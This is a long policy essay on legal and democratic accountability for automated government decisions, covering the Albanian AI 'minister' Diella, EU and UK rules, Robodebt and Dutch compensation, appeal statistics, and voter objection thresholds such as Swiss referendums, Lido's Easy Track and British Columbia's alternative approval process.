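The Court did not rule that the appointment was constitutional, a point the Bosnian broadcaster ATV stressed when the decision came out in October. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and wanted to examine the merits. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and they did not accept that calling Diella a minister was merely a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but objected that the majority had discussed questions the applicants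 had not raised, which could make it harder for someone else to bring those questions to the Court later.

The majority let Diella's title stand but stripped it of legal significance. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) concluded that Diella's appointment and operation remained in force. Eight days after the Court published its view that Diella was not a minister, the public broadcaster's report *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) still called it one in its headline. The title could matter in practice because a company that believes a software minister rejected its bid may not realise that it can complain about an ordinary official.

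### The European rules

The Albanian judges called for human oversight without defining it. EU law is more specific, although it spreads the answer over two regulations.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by legislation. Public bodies mostly depend on legislation, which is why Finland and Germany passed the automation laws described earlier.

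Under guidelines the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having an official confirm each result as a token gesture. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody could explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would have no duty to and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

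The ruling also affects public bodies that buy or share risk scores. If the hypothetical city scores its 2,000 housing-benefit files and officials stop the payments of nearly everyone above a certain score, the score is probably the decision, even if an official signs the letter. If officials instead investigate the files with the highest scores before deciding, the score only determines whom they check. The Court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, so cases between these two are open to dispute.

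In another judgment, from February 2025, the Court explained what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile-phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company that ran the check claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

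The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems as well as the decisions. It classes many uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing whether someone may receive or keep essential public benefits. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) lists the duties of an authority that uses such a system. The authority must follow the supplier's instructions, ensure that input data are relevant, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it when necessary. Before using the system, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights.

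The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. The Act also requires them to be aware of automation bias. A person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the authority for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but people may find it hard to use before those dates because it depends on a system counting as high-risk. The original Act gave public authorities until August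 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance.

The Act has another gap for routine decisions. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably not cover the coded rules that ended the benefit of the tenant with late wages, but a language-model agent that reviewed her case would probably be high-risk. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that the Act can exempt a system on the high-risk list if its actual use is harmless, but does not automatically extend the high-risk duties to an unlisted system that causes serious harm. Article 22 does apply to coded rules.

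### The British alternative

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains the change. The old restriction now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records. For other decisions, an organisation can rely on any of the usual legal grounds for processing data, but it must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

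A decision counts as automated under the British act if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The minister can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could clarify the test or weaken it.

The table below applies the three sets of rules to a reviewer from the previous section, who sees only the tenant's recorded income and a recommendation, and can confirm the recommendation with one click.

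| Rules | What the human must be able to do | Result for the one-click reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Consider all relevant data and change the decision | Probably an automated decision, and unlawful unless an exception applies |
| EU, AI Act (high-risk systems) | Understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it | Probably inadequate oversight, although the Act does not require a human decision in every case |
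| Britain, 2025 act | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Probably an automated decision, and usually lawful if the city provides the safeguards |

The British approach gives a city less reason to pretend that an official made the decision. It can admit that software ended the benefit and have its reviewers focus on people who object. An EU city without an authorising law is better off if it can claim that an official decided, which encourages nominal review that catches few errors. But the British tenant has to ask for a human to look at her case, and she may lose a month's rent before one does.

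Data-protection law also protects only natural persons. Sales points out that if a limited company owns the refused café, these rules provide no remedy for the use of its data. The company would have to rely on judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

British judges have used that power in two cases that Sales describes. In *Johnson* (2020), the government counted income for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, in the month when it arrived. If payday fell on a weekend and an employer paid a few days early, two salaries could count in one month and sharply reduce the benefit. The government argued that automated calculation for millions of claimants required simple inputs, but the Court of Appeal found the arrangement irrational. A city whose software ignored three months of late wages would be unlikely to persuade a court with the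 same argument.

### Minister, agency, reviewer, supplier

The second case, *Bridges* (2020), concerned a police force that used facial recognition on people in public places. Among other faults, the police had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. For commercial reasons, the supplier had refused to reveal its training data. The Court of Appeal accepted that the refusal might be understandable but ruled that it did not relieve the police of their own duty to check for bias.

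This is a sensible starting point for the tenant who wrongly lost her housing benefit. In law, the agency made the decision, so she can require the agency to explain it and can ask a court to overturn it. Kastanas and Pavlidis recall that when an algorithm lowered thousands of British students' exam grades in 2020, people were confused about whether the government, the exam regulator or the developers were responsible. The students needed one body that had to answer for the grades, regardless of who had caused the problem.

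A minister or council answers politically for choosing to automate, setting the rule and providing enough staff. Political responsibility is weak in individual cases, since one tenant's case will not bring down a council, but it is the only kind that covers the policy itself. The reviewer answers to her employer for how she did her job. She might be disciplined if she never opened the files, and criminally charged if she took a bribe.

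The supplier mostly answers to the agency. The tenant has no contract with the supplier, and many legal systems make it hard to recover purely financial losses without one. New EU rules on defective products, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and do not require proof of fault. But they compensate for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a tenant who had only lost her benefit. The AI Act does impose many obligations directly on suppliers, and Sales expects it to shift the regulatory burden from public bodies to private contractors. A city that builds its own system takes on the supplier's obligations too.

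The contract between the city and its supplier therefore determines who ultimately pays much of the cost. Suppose a fault affects all 50,000 of a year's decisions, and the city needs ten officials, at 60,000 euros each, to spend a year redoing them. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to its annual fee of 200,000 euros, the city pays the other 400,000. A higher limit would cost the city more, since the supplier would have to insure itself. The city should also insist on access to the logs, the test results and the version of the software behind each decision, because without them it may have to defend in court a decision that only its supplier can explain.

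### Gaps and crumple zones

Some philosophers doubt that we can fairly hold anyone responsible when software learns its own behaviour. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own rules through experience, its maker and operator may lose that control. It would then be unjust to blame them for the results, but the machine cannot bear the blame either.

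The argument has some force for agents built on language models, which can fail in ways nobody foresaw. But the city chose to give such an agent power over people's rent when it knew, or should have known, that it could not predict everything the agent would do. It can answer for that choice and for the limits it set. Coded rules hardly raise the problem. In Robodebt, the software did what officials had asked for, and the difficulty was finding out which of them had known it was unlawful.

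M. C. Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which blame lands on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. But the operators believed a valve was closed because of a light on their control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

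In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators said she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised the company's safety culture and its failure to monitor its drivers. Uber had relied on the driver's attention as its last safeguard, although people's attention predictably fades when they spend hours watching a machine that rarely needs help.

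The one-click reviewer is in a similar position. Her name is on the letter, and the log shows she spent 40 seconds on the file. It may not show that her manager gave her 80 files a day or that the tenant's explanation was in another archive. Ben Green raises the same concern when he objects that human oversight can shift blame away from the managers who chose a system.

The simplest reply to both Matthias and Elish is that the law can make the agency liable for every wrongful automated decision without finding a guilty person. Employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes. The tenant then gets her money without proving who was careless, and the reviewer doesn't have to pay. Similarly, a city has to correct a tired clerk's honest mistake even though it may be nobody's fault.

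This reply deals well with compensation if legislators adopt such a rule, but often they haven't. In England, for example, proving that a public body acted unlawfully does not by itself entitle a person to damages. Liability also does less to change behaviour when taxpayers provide the money. If the Robodebt inquiries had stopped once the victims had their money, the two officials whom the anti-corruption commission later found corrupt would never have had to explain themselves.

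Some sanctions can't be transferred to an agency. The Albanian opposition asked whom the police would arrest. If an official rigs the data that Diella uses, that official has committed the crime and can be arrested. If an unforeseen fault gives the contract to the wrong company, there may be no crime and nobody to arrest, but a court can still annul the award. The hard case is a manager who suspects that the software is wrong and deliberately avoids finding out. It may be impossible to prove what she knew unless she had a duty to test the software and sign the results. A city can assign that duty before launch to a named manager with the power to stop the system. It could also protect reviewers from discipline for missed errors unless they had the evidence, time and authority to catch them.

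## Appeals, corrections and repayment

The city is legally responsible for wrongly ending the benefit of the tenant whose employer paid her late, but it may never correct the mistake unless she notices it and objects. She needs to know that software ended her benefit and why, to reach an official who can change the decision, and to keep her home while she waits. If she wins, the city has to decide whether to help other tenants with the same problem.

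### A letter the tenant can use

A useful letter would explain to the tenant that software ended her benefit because the wage register shows 4,500 euros for May, above the limit of 2,000 euros, and that the software counts wages in the month an employer pays them. She could then see that it had treated three months' wages as one month's, and send in her payslips. The least useful letter would tell her only that she is no longer eligible.

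Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that notice is useful only if people receive it in time to act and understand what they can do. During Robodebt, even the experienced lawyers who challenged the scheme in court did not know exactly how it worked, because the government kept the method secret. An Australian privacy rule that takes effect in December 2026 may require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies that they use automated decisions, but not how the software works. Such a disclosure would not have helped the tenant find the error.

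The legal scholar Danielle Citron made the original argument for stronger safeguards in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Traditionally, the public could comment when an American agency made a general rule, and a person received notice and a hearing when the agency applied the rule to her. Citron argued that software combines the two steps without the protections of either. Programmers in effect write rules without public debate, and people may lose their benefits under those rules without learning why. Systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could reconstruct a decision.

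A hearing may not solve this problem, because the officer in charge may assume that the computer is right. An expert could explain the program's faults, but Citron thought the cost-benefit test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* would probably not entitle a claimant to an expert. Suppose an expert charges 30,000 euros to examine the city's software, and the tenant stands to lose 4,800 euros a year. The fee looks excessive for one case, but if the same line of code wrongly ended the benefits of 60 tenants, together they would lose 288,000 euros a year. Citron proposed that agencies take on part of the burden through an "inquisitorial model of quality control", investigating their own systems instead of relying on each claimant to prove a fault.

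The official who hears the tenant's appeal must be able to read her payslips, change the result and question how the programmer coded the rule. If he only runs the program again, he will get the same answer. He must also be easy to reach. Australians who disputed a debt under Robodebt had to go through two internal reviews before they could apply to an independent tribunal, although the law required only one. Carney also describes how the department avoided or delayed the formal decision that a person needed to appeal.

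The tenant's rent is still due during the appeal, so the city could suspend its decision and keep paying her until the appeal is decided. If 20 tenants appealed and each received two more payments of 400 euros, this would cost 16,000 euros. If half of them lost, the city would have to recover or write off 8,000 euros. That is a modest cost for preventing evictions, though suspension might encourage some hopeless appeals. Suspending a refusal would still leave the café owner without a permit, so she would need temporary permission to put out her tables.

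### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Suppose 1,000 of the city's 50,000 decisions in a year are wrong. 100 of the people affected by these errors appeal, and so do 100 people whose decisions were correct. The appeals officers uphold all 100 correct decisions but recognise only 80 of the 100 errors appealed.

| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |
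| Appeals | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Successful appeals | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Decisions left unchanged | 920 | 49,000 | 49,920 |

The mayor can truthfully report that only 0.4 percent of decisions were appealed, even though 92 percent of the errors remain uncorrected. A critic could make the system look worse than it is by citing the 40 percent of appeals that succeeded, when only 2 percent of all decisions were wrong.

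If a share *a* of the people wronged appeal and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, the share of errors left uncorrected is 1 − *as*. In the city this is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.92. If appeals officers recognised every error brought to them, 90 percent of errors would still remain, because only a tenth of the people wronged appeal. If half of them appealed and officers were no more accurate, 60 percent would remain. The city would therefore gain more by making appeals easier than by making them more accurate.

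A city that makes more errors can receive fewer appeals. If a second city made 5,000 errors, five times as many as the first, but sent such vague letters that only 1 percent of the people wronged appealed, it would receive 50 appeals from them. Another 100 from people whose decisions were correct would bring the total to 150, still fewer than in the first city. Random reviews like those of American food benefits would show that the second city made more errors.

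Robodebt shows how low the appeal rate can be. Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the independent tribunal. He uses the Royal Commission's total of 794,000 debts, which implies that the tribunal saw roughly 400. The Commission counted 526,000 people with these debts, more than the court's count of 433,000.

The tribunal ruled against the government in about 210 cases, and the government did not appeal any of them. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and possibly to a ruling that the government had to apply to everyone. By accepting each ruling, the government could correct that person's debt and continue to pursue the others.

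### Reopening every case with the same fault

Suppose the late-wages fault ended the benefits of 60 tenants last year. Six appealed and five won, so 55 are still owed money. If the city had a duty to reopen similar cases, the first successful appeal would require it to look for the others. It would stop the software from ending more benefits for this reason and search the wage register for tenants with no wages in one month and unusually high wages soon afterwards. The search might find 90 files, including some decided correctly. An official spending twenty minutes on each could review them all in 30 hours, and the city could pay the arrears without waiting for anyone to apply.

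This works only if the city can find the affected cases. The Australian department had not marked Robodebt cases in its files, so to count those that had reached the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. A log that records the rule and software version behind each decision would make affected cases much easier to find. Faults in language-model agents may be harder to trace, because a misread payslip might leave no distinctive mark in the log. The city might have to run the corrected agent on all the old files and ask officials to read those where the result changed.

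Countries differ in how far back they correct benefit errors. In Germany, a social-security authority that discovers it unlawfully refused a benefit must withdraw the refusal, even after the deadline for appeals, and generally pays up to four years of arrears. In Britain, when a court finds a legal error in one claimant's case, other claimants affected by the same error are generally entitled to corrected payments only from the date of the ruling. The British rule protects the budget, but claimants who did not know about the error lose the money they should have received before the ruling.

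In 2024, Australia gave a new tribunal more power to deal with repeated errors. Its president can refer a systemic problem to ministers, departments or an advisory council, and a department must report within three months on what it has done. Carney welcomes this but notes that nothing guarantees that the errors will be corrected. The first referral concerned software that had assigned earnings to the wrong benefit fortnights, causing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. The department had already paused recovery of the resulting debts. The council declined to hold an inquiry, and the matter ended with retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary.

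A fault may also have caused the city to pay some people too much. If the city demanded this money back when it reopened cases, tenants would have good reason to fear corrections. It would be fairer to pay everyone who received too little and write off overpayments that recipients could not reasonably have noticed, although taxpayers would bear the cost of both.

### Preventing errors or repairing them

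Carney tested the Australian reforms by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. He concluded that individuals now have better remedies, but that these are too slow for mass automation. Robodebt could raise 20,000 debts a week, about as many as officials had raised by hand in a year.

This seems to be a strong argument for preventing errors before launch, but Carney is sceptical of many preventive measures. A government that hopes to save billions is unlikely to publicise its plan before announcing the budget, and a later consultation may be a formality because ministers have already decided. He thinks independent public hearings before launch, like those for planning permission, would probably be adequate, but that governments would reject them because of the cost and delay. He would introduce automated schemes as trials and create a regulator with enforcement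 powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints.

Another Australian failure strengthens the case for such a regulator. In April 2022 a change in the law let officials choose whether to cancel certain jobseekers' payments, but the software still treated cancellation as mandatory. The tribunal did not detect the problem, and after recognising it the department took ten months to pause the penalties. Someone who compared the software with the new law could have found the fault without any appeal.

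Trials also make the damage easier to repair. If the city first used its housing-benefit software on 100 of its 2,000 files, the late-wages fault would harm about three tenants instead of 60. The trial would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such tenant (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), though someone would still have to recognise the mistake. A fault that affected only one file in 1,000 would probably not appear in the trial, so the city would still need a way to correct errors after the full launch.

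### Compensation in Australia and the Netherlands

To refund a Robodebt payment, the government needed to know only how much the person had paid. Compensating people for the harm has taken much longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that claimants received about 112 million Australian dollars in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and the Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides another 475 million in compensation, 13.5 million for legal costs and up to 60 million for administration. According to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Robodebt has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars in total.

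SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the 475 million dollars, an average of 3,800 dollars each. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) stated that people had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim, and late registrations closed on 15 May. The number who registered is less than a third of the 433,000 people from whom the government had unlawfully claimed money, though not all of them were necessarily eligible. Claimants who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not begin until about mid-2028, so someone the government wrongly pursued in 2016 could wait twelve years.

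The Dutch government offered each recognised victim of the childcare-benefits affair at least 30,000 euros. In answers published by the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government reported that about 60 percent of victims received exactly this amount after a full assessment, while the others received more. The average payment was about 40,400 euros. The government had paid just over 1.7 billion euros by the end of 2025, which implies that about 42,000 parents were paid.

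More than 69,000 people had applied. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024) shows that just over 50,000 had completed or waived the full assessment by October 2024. Officials finished almost all the rest by the end of 2025, five years after the parliamentary inquiry.

Some parents were still waiting for compensation for further losses. In January 2025 a commission advised handling these claims through two routes with generous standard sums, and the government adopted the advice, according to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026). Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that handles such claims, reported that its work had cost more than planned, partly because the ministry wanted so many documents as proof of damage. Parents had to supply these documents even if they had earlier lost a whole year's benefit over missing paperwork.

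Standard payments are faster but may give some people more than they lost, a possibility senators raised with the Dutch government. Individual assessment is more precise, but for most Dutch parents it did not raise the payment above the minimum. The city could automatically pay arrears plus a standard sum for the delay, and individually assess only tenants who claim larger losses, such as the cost of an eviction.

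### Appeals written and decided by AI

Language models make it much easier to write an appeal. PA Consulting's *How can government prepare for agentic flooding?* reports that public services are receiving more correspondence and longer, more complex submissions, and notes that the effort of dealing with government used to limit demand. The firm advises governments, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but products that could contribute to it already exist. In 2025 a British service called Objector began selling AI-assisted objections to planning applications.

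Suppose that, because of AI, half of the 1,000 people wronged by the city appeal, along with 2,000 people whose cases it decided correctly. The city would receive 2,500 appeals a year instead of 200. At two hours each, they would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three officials. If officials still recognised 80 percent of the errors, they would correct 400 errors instead of 80. But if the city kept only enough staff for 200 appeals a year, one year's appeals would take more than twelve years to clear.

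A fee or a complicated form would reduce the number of appeals but also deter many people with good cases. It would be better to group appeals that concern the same fault, decide the common question once and reopen the other affected files.

Software can also help decide appeals. In 2024 Nevada's employment agency agreed to use a Google system that analyses transcripts of unemployment-appeal hearings and recommends a ruling to the human referee. This could save hours of writing, but a referee who reads the recommendation first may defer to it, as Citron feared hearing officers would. It would be safer to let software grant straightforward appeals but not reject any. The city would still need random checks, because people could use AI to forge payslips as well as to write letters.

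A second program that reviews the first one's decisions should use different evidence, such as payslips, so that it does not repeat errors in the wage register. Its programmers should work from the council's rule instead of the first program's specification, and the second program should not be given the first one's answer.

Buying the second program from another company is not enough to prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

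The city can measure independence by running both programs on cases whose correct answers it knows. Suppose each program gets 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, both programs will be wrong in about four cases, and the second will expose about 196 of the first one's errors. If both are wrong in 80 cases, the second exposes only 120. The test must include people with late wages and other irregular incomes, because otherwise both programs could make the same mistake about them and still appear independent.

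## Letting citizens block a routine decision or put it to a vote

An appeal can help a tenant who has lost her benefit. It does little about a decision that harms many people slightly, such as another 3 percent cut to the bus line, because no single passenger loses enough to appeal. An objection threshold lets voters intervene in such cases. The city publishes a decision, which takes effect after a waiting period unless a set number or share of voters object. If enough do, the decision either fails or goes to the council or a public vote.

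Objections make more sense for changes that apply to everyone than for decisions about one person. General changes include the yearly café fee, a bus timetable or a new way of counting income for housing benefits. If the city published the tenant's case, however, her neighbours would learn her income and could stop her benefit because they disliked her. Whether she qualifies depends on the facts and the law, and an appeal can settle that.

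### A vote on request in Switzerland

Swiss voters have been able to challenge acts of their national parliament since 1874. If 50,000 of them sign a demand within 100 days of an act's official publication, the act goes to a nationwide vote, called an optional referendum. Eight of the country's 26 cantons (states) can also demand one, according to a Swiss Parliament fact sheet.

According to Swissinfo, about 6 percent of parliament's decisions have gone to a vote in this way. By 2021 voters had decided on 200 challenged acts and upheld 116 of them, or 58 percent. At these rates, voters overturned about one parliamentary decision in forty. Their influence is probably greater, since members of parliament who expect a challenge have a reason to drop an unpopular clause.

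Collecting the signatures takes effort. Marc Bühlmann records that three drives against tax treaties failed in 2012 with between 46,848 and 48,604 of the 50,000 signatures required. The threshold for acts of parliament rose from 30,000 to 50,000 in 1977, according to Social Report's *Initiated referenda 1960-2011*. It has not changed since, while the population has grown by about half, so it has become easier to meet. A city could avoid this by setting its threshold as a share of voters.

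A challenged act normally cannot take effect before the vote, which helps its opponents. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, as observing that voters are more likely to reject a rule before they have seen it applied. Waiting can also do harm when a decision is urgent. Swiss voters can challenge an emergency act only if it is meant to last more than a year, and some votes take place after an act is already in force. A city could likewise start paying a higher housing benefit immediately and let voters object afterwards.

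### Lido's routine motions

Lido, an organisation on the Ethereum blockchain, uses objections to govern its everyday business. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that can also store and run programs. Lido's customers deposit Ethereum's currency, ether, and receive tokens called stETH in exchange. The deposited ether earns a return by helping to secure the network. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on proposals, and programs on the blockchain can carry out the ones they approve.

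At first, token holders had to approve every small grant. Lido's *Optimizing DAO Governance with Easy Track* explains that such proposals sometimes failed although nobody opposed them, because too few holders voted. Lido tried bundling several proposals into one vote, but a dispute over one could hold up the rest.

Lido's solution was Easy Track, in which silence counts as approval. According to Lido's *Guide to Easy Track*, only authorised parties, mostly committees, can propose motions, and only of certain types, such as a transfer to the grants programme. A motion passes after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5 percent of all LDO object. Anyone may then run the program that carries it out, and holders can still object until somebody does. Up to 20 motions can be open at once; the limit was originally 12.

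Token-holders can change these settings by an ordinary vote, but Lido's *LIP-3*, the proposal that introduced the system, ruled out a threshold above 5 percent or a wait of less than 48 hours. A group of developers can pause all motions until a full vote restarts them.

Lido does not appear to publish a count of the motions that holders have blocked. Motion 309, from January 2023, is listed with no objections against a threshold of 5 million LDO (Lido, 2023), but one motion is weak evidence about the others. Without a total, an outsider can't tell whether the committees propose only what the holders want or whether few holders review the motions.

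The threshold is also higher than it seems, because few holders vote. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025) reports that a major reform passed with 53.6 million LDO in favour, just over the required minimum of 50 million, and that this turnout was typical. An objection therefore needs 5 million LDO, about 9 percent of the usual turnout.

That reform introduced Dual Governance, which protects customers from LDO holders whose interests differ from theirs. Lido's *Governance Stack* says proposals affecting the staking service wait at least three days. If customers who oppose a proposal lock up more than 1 percent of all stETH, proposals stay blocked for 5 to 45 days, depending on the amount. Above 10 percent, proposals stay blocked until the opponents have left. Those who leave must wait a further 60 to 180 days for their ether, according to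 Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 similar organisations and found that only two, Lido and Frax, treat silence as approval. They argue that such a system has to restrict who can propose motions, because attackers could otherwise exhaust voters with repeated harmful proposals.

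A city could copy Lido's short list of permitted motions, the limits on its settings and the rule that greater opposition brings a longer delay. But it would have to count each voter's objection once, whereas Lido gives more votes to people who hold more LDO. Anyone who buys 0.5 percent of LDO can block a motion alone, and *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found voting rights highly concentrated across 21 such organisations. Lido's customers can also withdraw their money and leave, while a passenger who depends on the bus line might have to move house.

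Another difference is that people propose Lido's motions and code only executes them, so the committees' working hours limit the number of motions. The city's software would propose changes itself and could produce hundreds overnight.

A routine motion can also take effect before an earlier full vote ends. Lido has accepted that this can happen with Easy Track motions when the full vote began up to two days earlier. A city should freeze routine changes to anything on which a vote is pending.

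### How many voters have to notice

In the example city, the threshold of 0.5 percent of 150,000 voters is 750 objections. Suppose 60 percent of voters would oppose a bus cut if they knew about it, and all who do know object. The cut still passes if fewer than 1,250 people notice it, or about 0.83 percent of voters (0.5 / 0.6).

In practice, most people who dislike a timetable won't fill in a form. If *t* is the threshold, *q* the share of voters who would oppose the decision and *r* the share of informed opponents who actually object, the share of voters who must notice it is:

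*m* = *t* / (*q* × *r*)

If one informed opponent in ten objects, *m* is 0.005 / (0.6 × 0.1), or 8.3 percent, and 12,500 people have to notice the cut. With a threshold of 10 percent, *m* is 167 percent, so the cut would pass even if every voter in the city knew about it.

The city therefore has to limit the number of notices. Suppose every voter spends ten minutes a month reading notices, takes two minutes on each, and picks them at random. Each voter then reads 60 a year. If the city publishes 720 notices a year, one voter in twelve will read any given notice, which just meets the 8.3 percent needed. If only a tenth of voters read notices, the city can publish no more than 72. If it published all 50,000 automated decisions, only 0.12 percent of voters would read any given one, even if every voter read 60.

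Lido's limit of 20 open motions would be too loose for this purpose, because it allows about 2,400 motions a year with a three-day wait. Lido has raised the limit over time. In *Increasing number of active Easy Track motions run simultaneously* (2023), token-holders chose between 16 and 24, and most voted for 16.

Voters choose which notices to read. A resident could ask for alerts about her own bus line, and a journalist or passengers' association might read every notice and warn others. The city can help by stating at the top of each notice how much service the line has lost since the last vote, not just the latest cut.

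People who watch closely can still tire or become complacent. Pahari and colleagues describe a 2024 attack on Compound, another token-run organisation, where proposals need votes in favour to pass. The attackers made three malicious proposals, and opposition fell each time. The third passed, with 82 percent of the votes in favour arriving in the last 34 minutes. Opponents had probably expected it to fail like the first two. A city could reduce this risk by preventing its software from proposing substantially the same change for a year after voters block it.

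### Silence in British Columbia

The Canadian province of British Columbia lets councils treat silence as consent to much larger decisions, including long-term loans and boundary changes. Under the procedure in the Government of British Columbia's *Alternative approval process for local government*, a council may proceed unless at least 10 percent of voters in the affected area submit signed forms objecting. Voters have at least 30 days to do this. If they reach the threshold, the council can hold a vote within 80 days or pause the plan and consider alternatives.

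The number of objections varies widely. PQB News reports that an exchange of parkland in the Regional District of Nanaimo went ahead after three objections among an estimated 136,802 voters. In the city of Nanaimo, 3,035 people objected to a loan in 2023, fewer than half the number needed, according to the City of Nanaimo's *Alternative Approval Process Results* (2023). A year later, 8,655 people objected to a loan of 90 million Canadian dollars, which exceeded the threshold of 7,974, so the loan lacked approval, according to the City of Nanaimo's *Alternative Approval Process Results* (2024). In 2026, a boundary extension drew 287 objections, according to NanaimoNewsNOW's *Nanaimo municipal boundary extension passes AAP* (2026).

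Three objections to a land exchange could mean that nearly everyone approved or that hardly anyone had heard of it. In Saanich, a district next to the provincial capital, the second explanation seems likely for a 150-million-dollar loan the council proposed in 2025. About 50 volunteers went door to door to oppose it. Their leader told Black Press Media (*B.C. municipalities fast-track borrowing with ‘silent consent’ tool*, 2025) that 99 of 100 residents hadn't known about the process, and that most were eager to sign once they understood it. Her figure is rough, since she was campaigning against the loan, and some people may sign just to be polite.

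The campaign succeeded, as the District of Saanich counted 10,613 valid objections (*Alternative Approval Process results for Saanich Operations Centre Redevelopment Project*, 2025) and the threshold was 8,735, according to Black Press Media's *Shut down*. The residents' group said it had delivered 8,276 forms itself, according to Brennae's *Saanich group says it may have the numbers to stall operations centre* (2025). If nearly all of those were valid, only about 2,300 came from elsewhere. Without the volunteers, the council would probably have treated residents' silence as consent.

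A city can survey voters to find out whether a lack of objections means they approve of a decision. After the waiting period, it could phone 400 randomly chosen voters, ask whether they had heard of the decision, explain it, and ask whether they would have objected. The percentages would normally be accurate to within about five points if the people who answered were typical of all voters. If 5 percent had heard of the decision and 60 percent would have objected, the city should not treat the lack of objections as approval.

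### Small groups and false names

A low threshold has the opposite weakness, because a small minority can reach it. If 99 percent of voters support a new bus route, half of the remaining 1 percent, or 750 people, could stop it. Social media makes opponents easier to organise. Peninsula News Review's *Province denies Sidney's request to change voter engagement rules* reports that a councillor in a British Columbian town wanted the threshold raised above 10 percent for this reason. The province refused, saying the existing figure balanced the interests of voters and local government.

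The Swiss system lets a minority demand a vote by collecting signatures. Organised groups increasingly launch the signature drives, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland's referendum habit* (2026) quotes a retired politician as saying that a million francs can buy 100,000 signatures. But whoever pays for the signatures still has to persuade a majority of those who vote.

Votes are expensive, so the city could use two thresholds, much as Dual Governance does. If 750 people objected, the decision would pause for 30 days and the council would have to respond in public. If 4,500 objected, or 3 percent of voters, it would go to a vote on the next regular polling day. For a local change, the city should base the thresholds on the number of people affected. Otherwise, if 1,000 people use a bus line, three-quarters of them would have to object just to pause a change to it.

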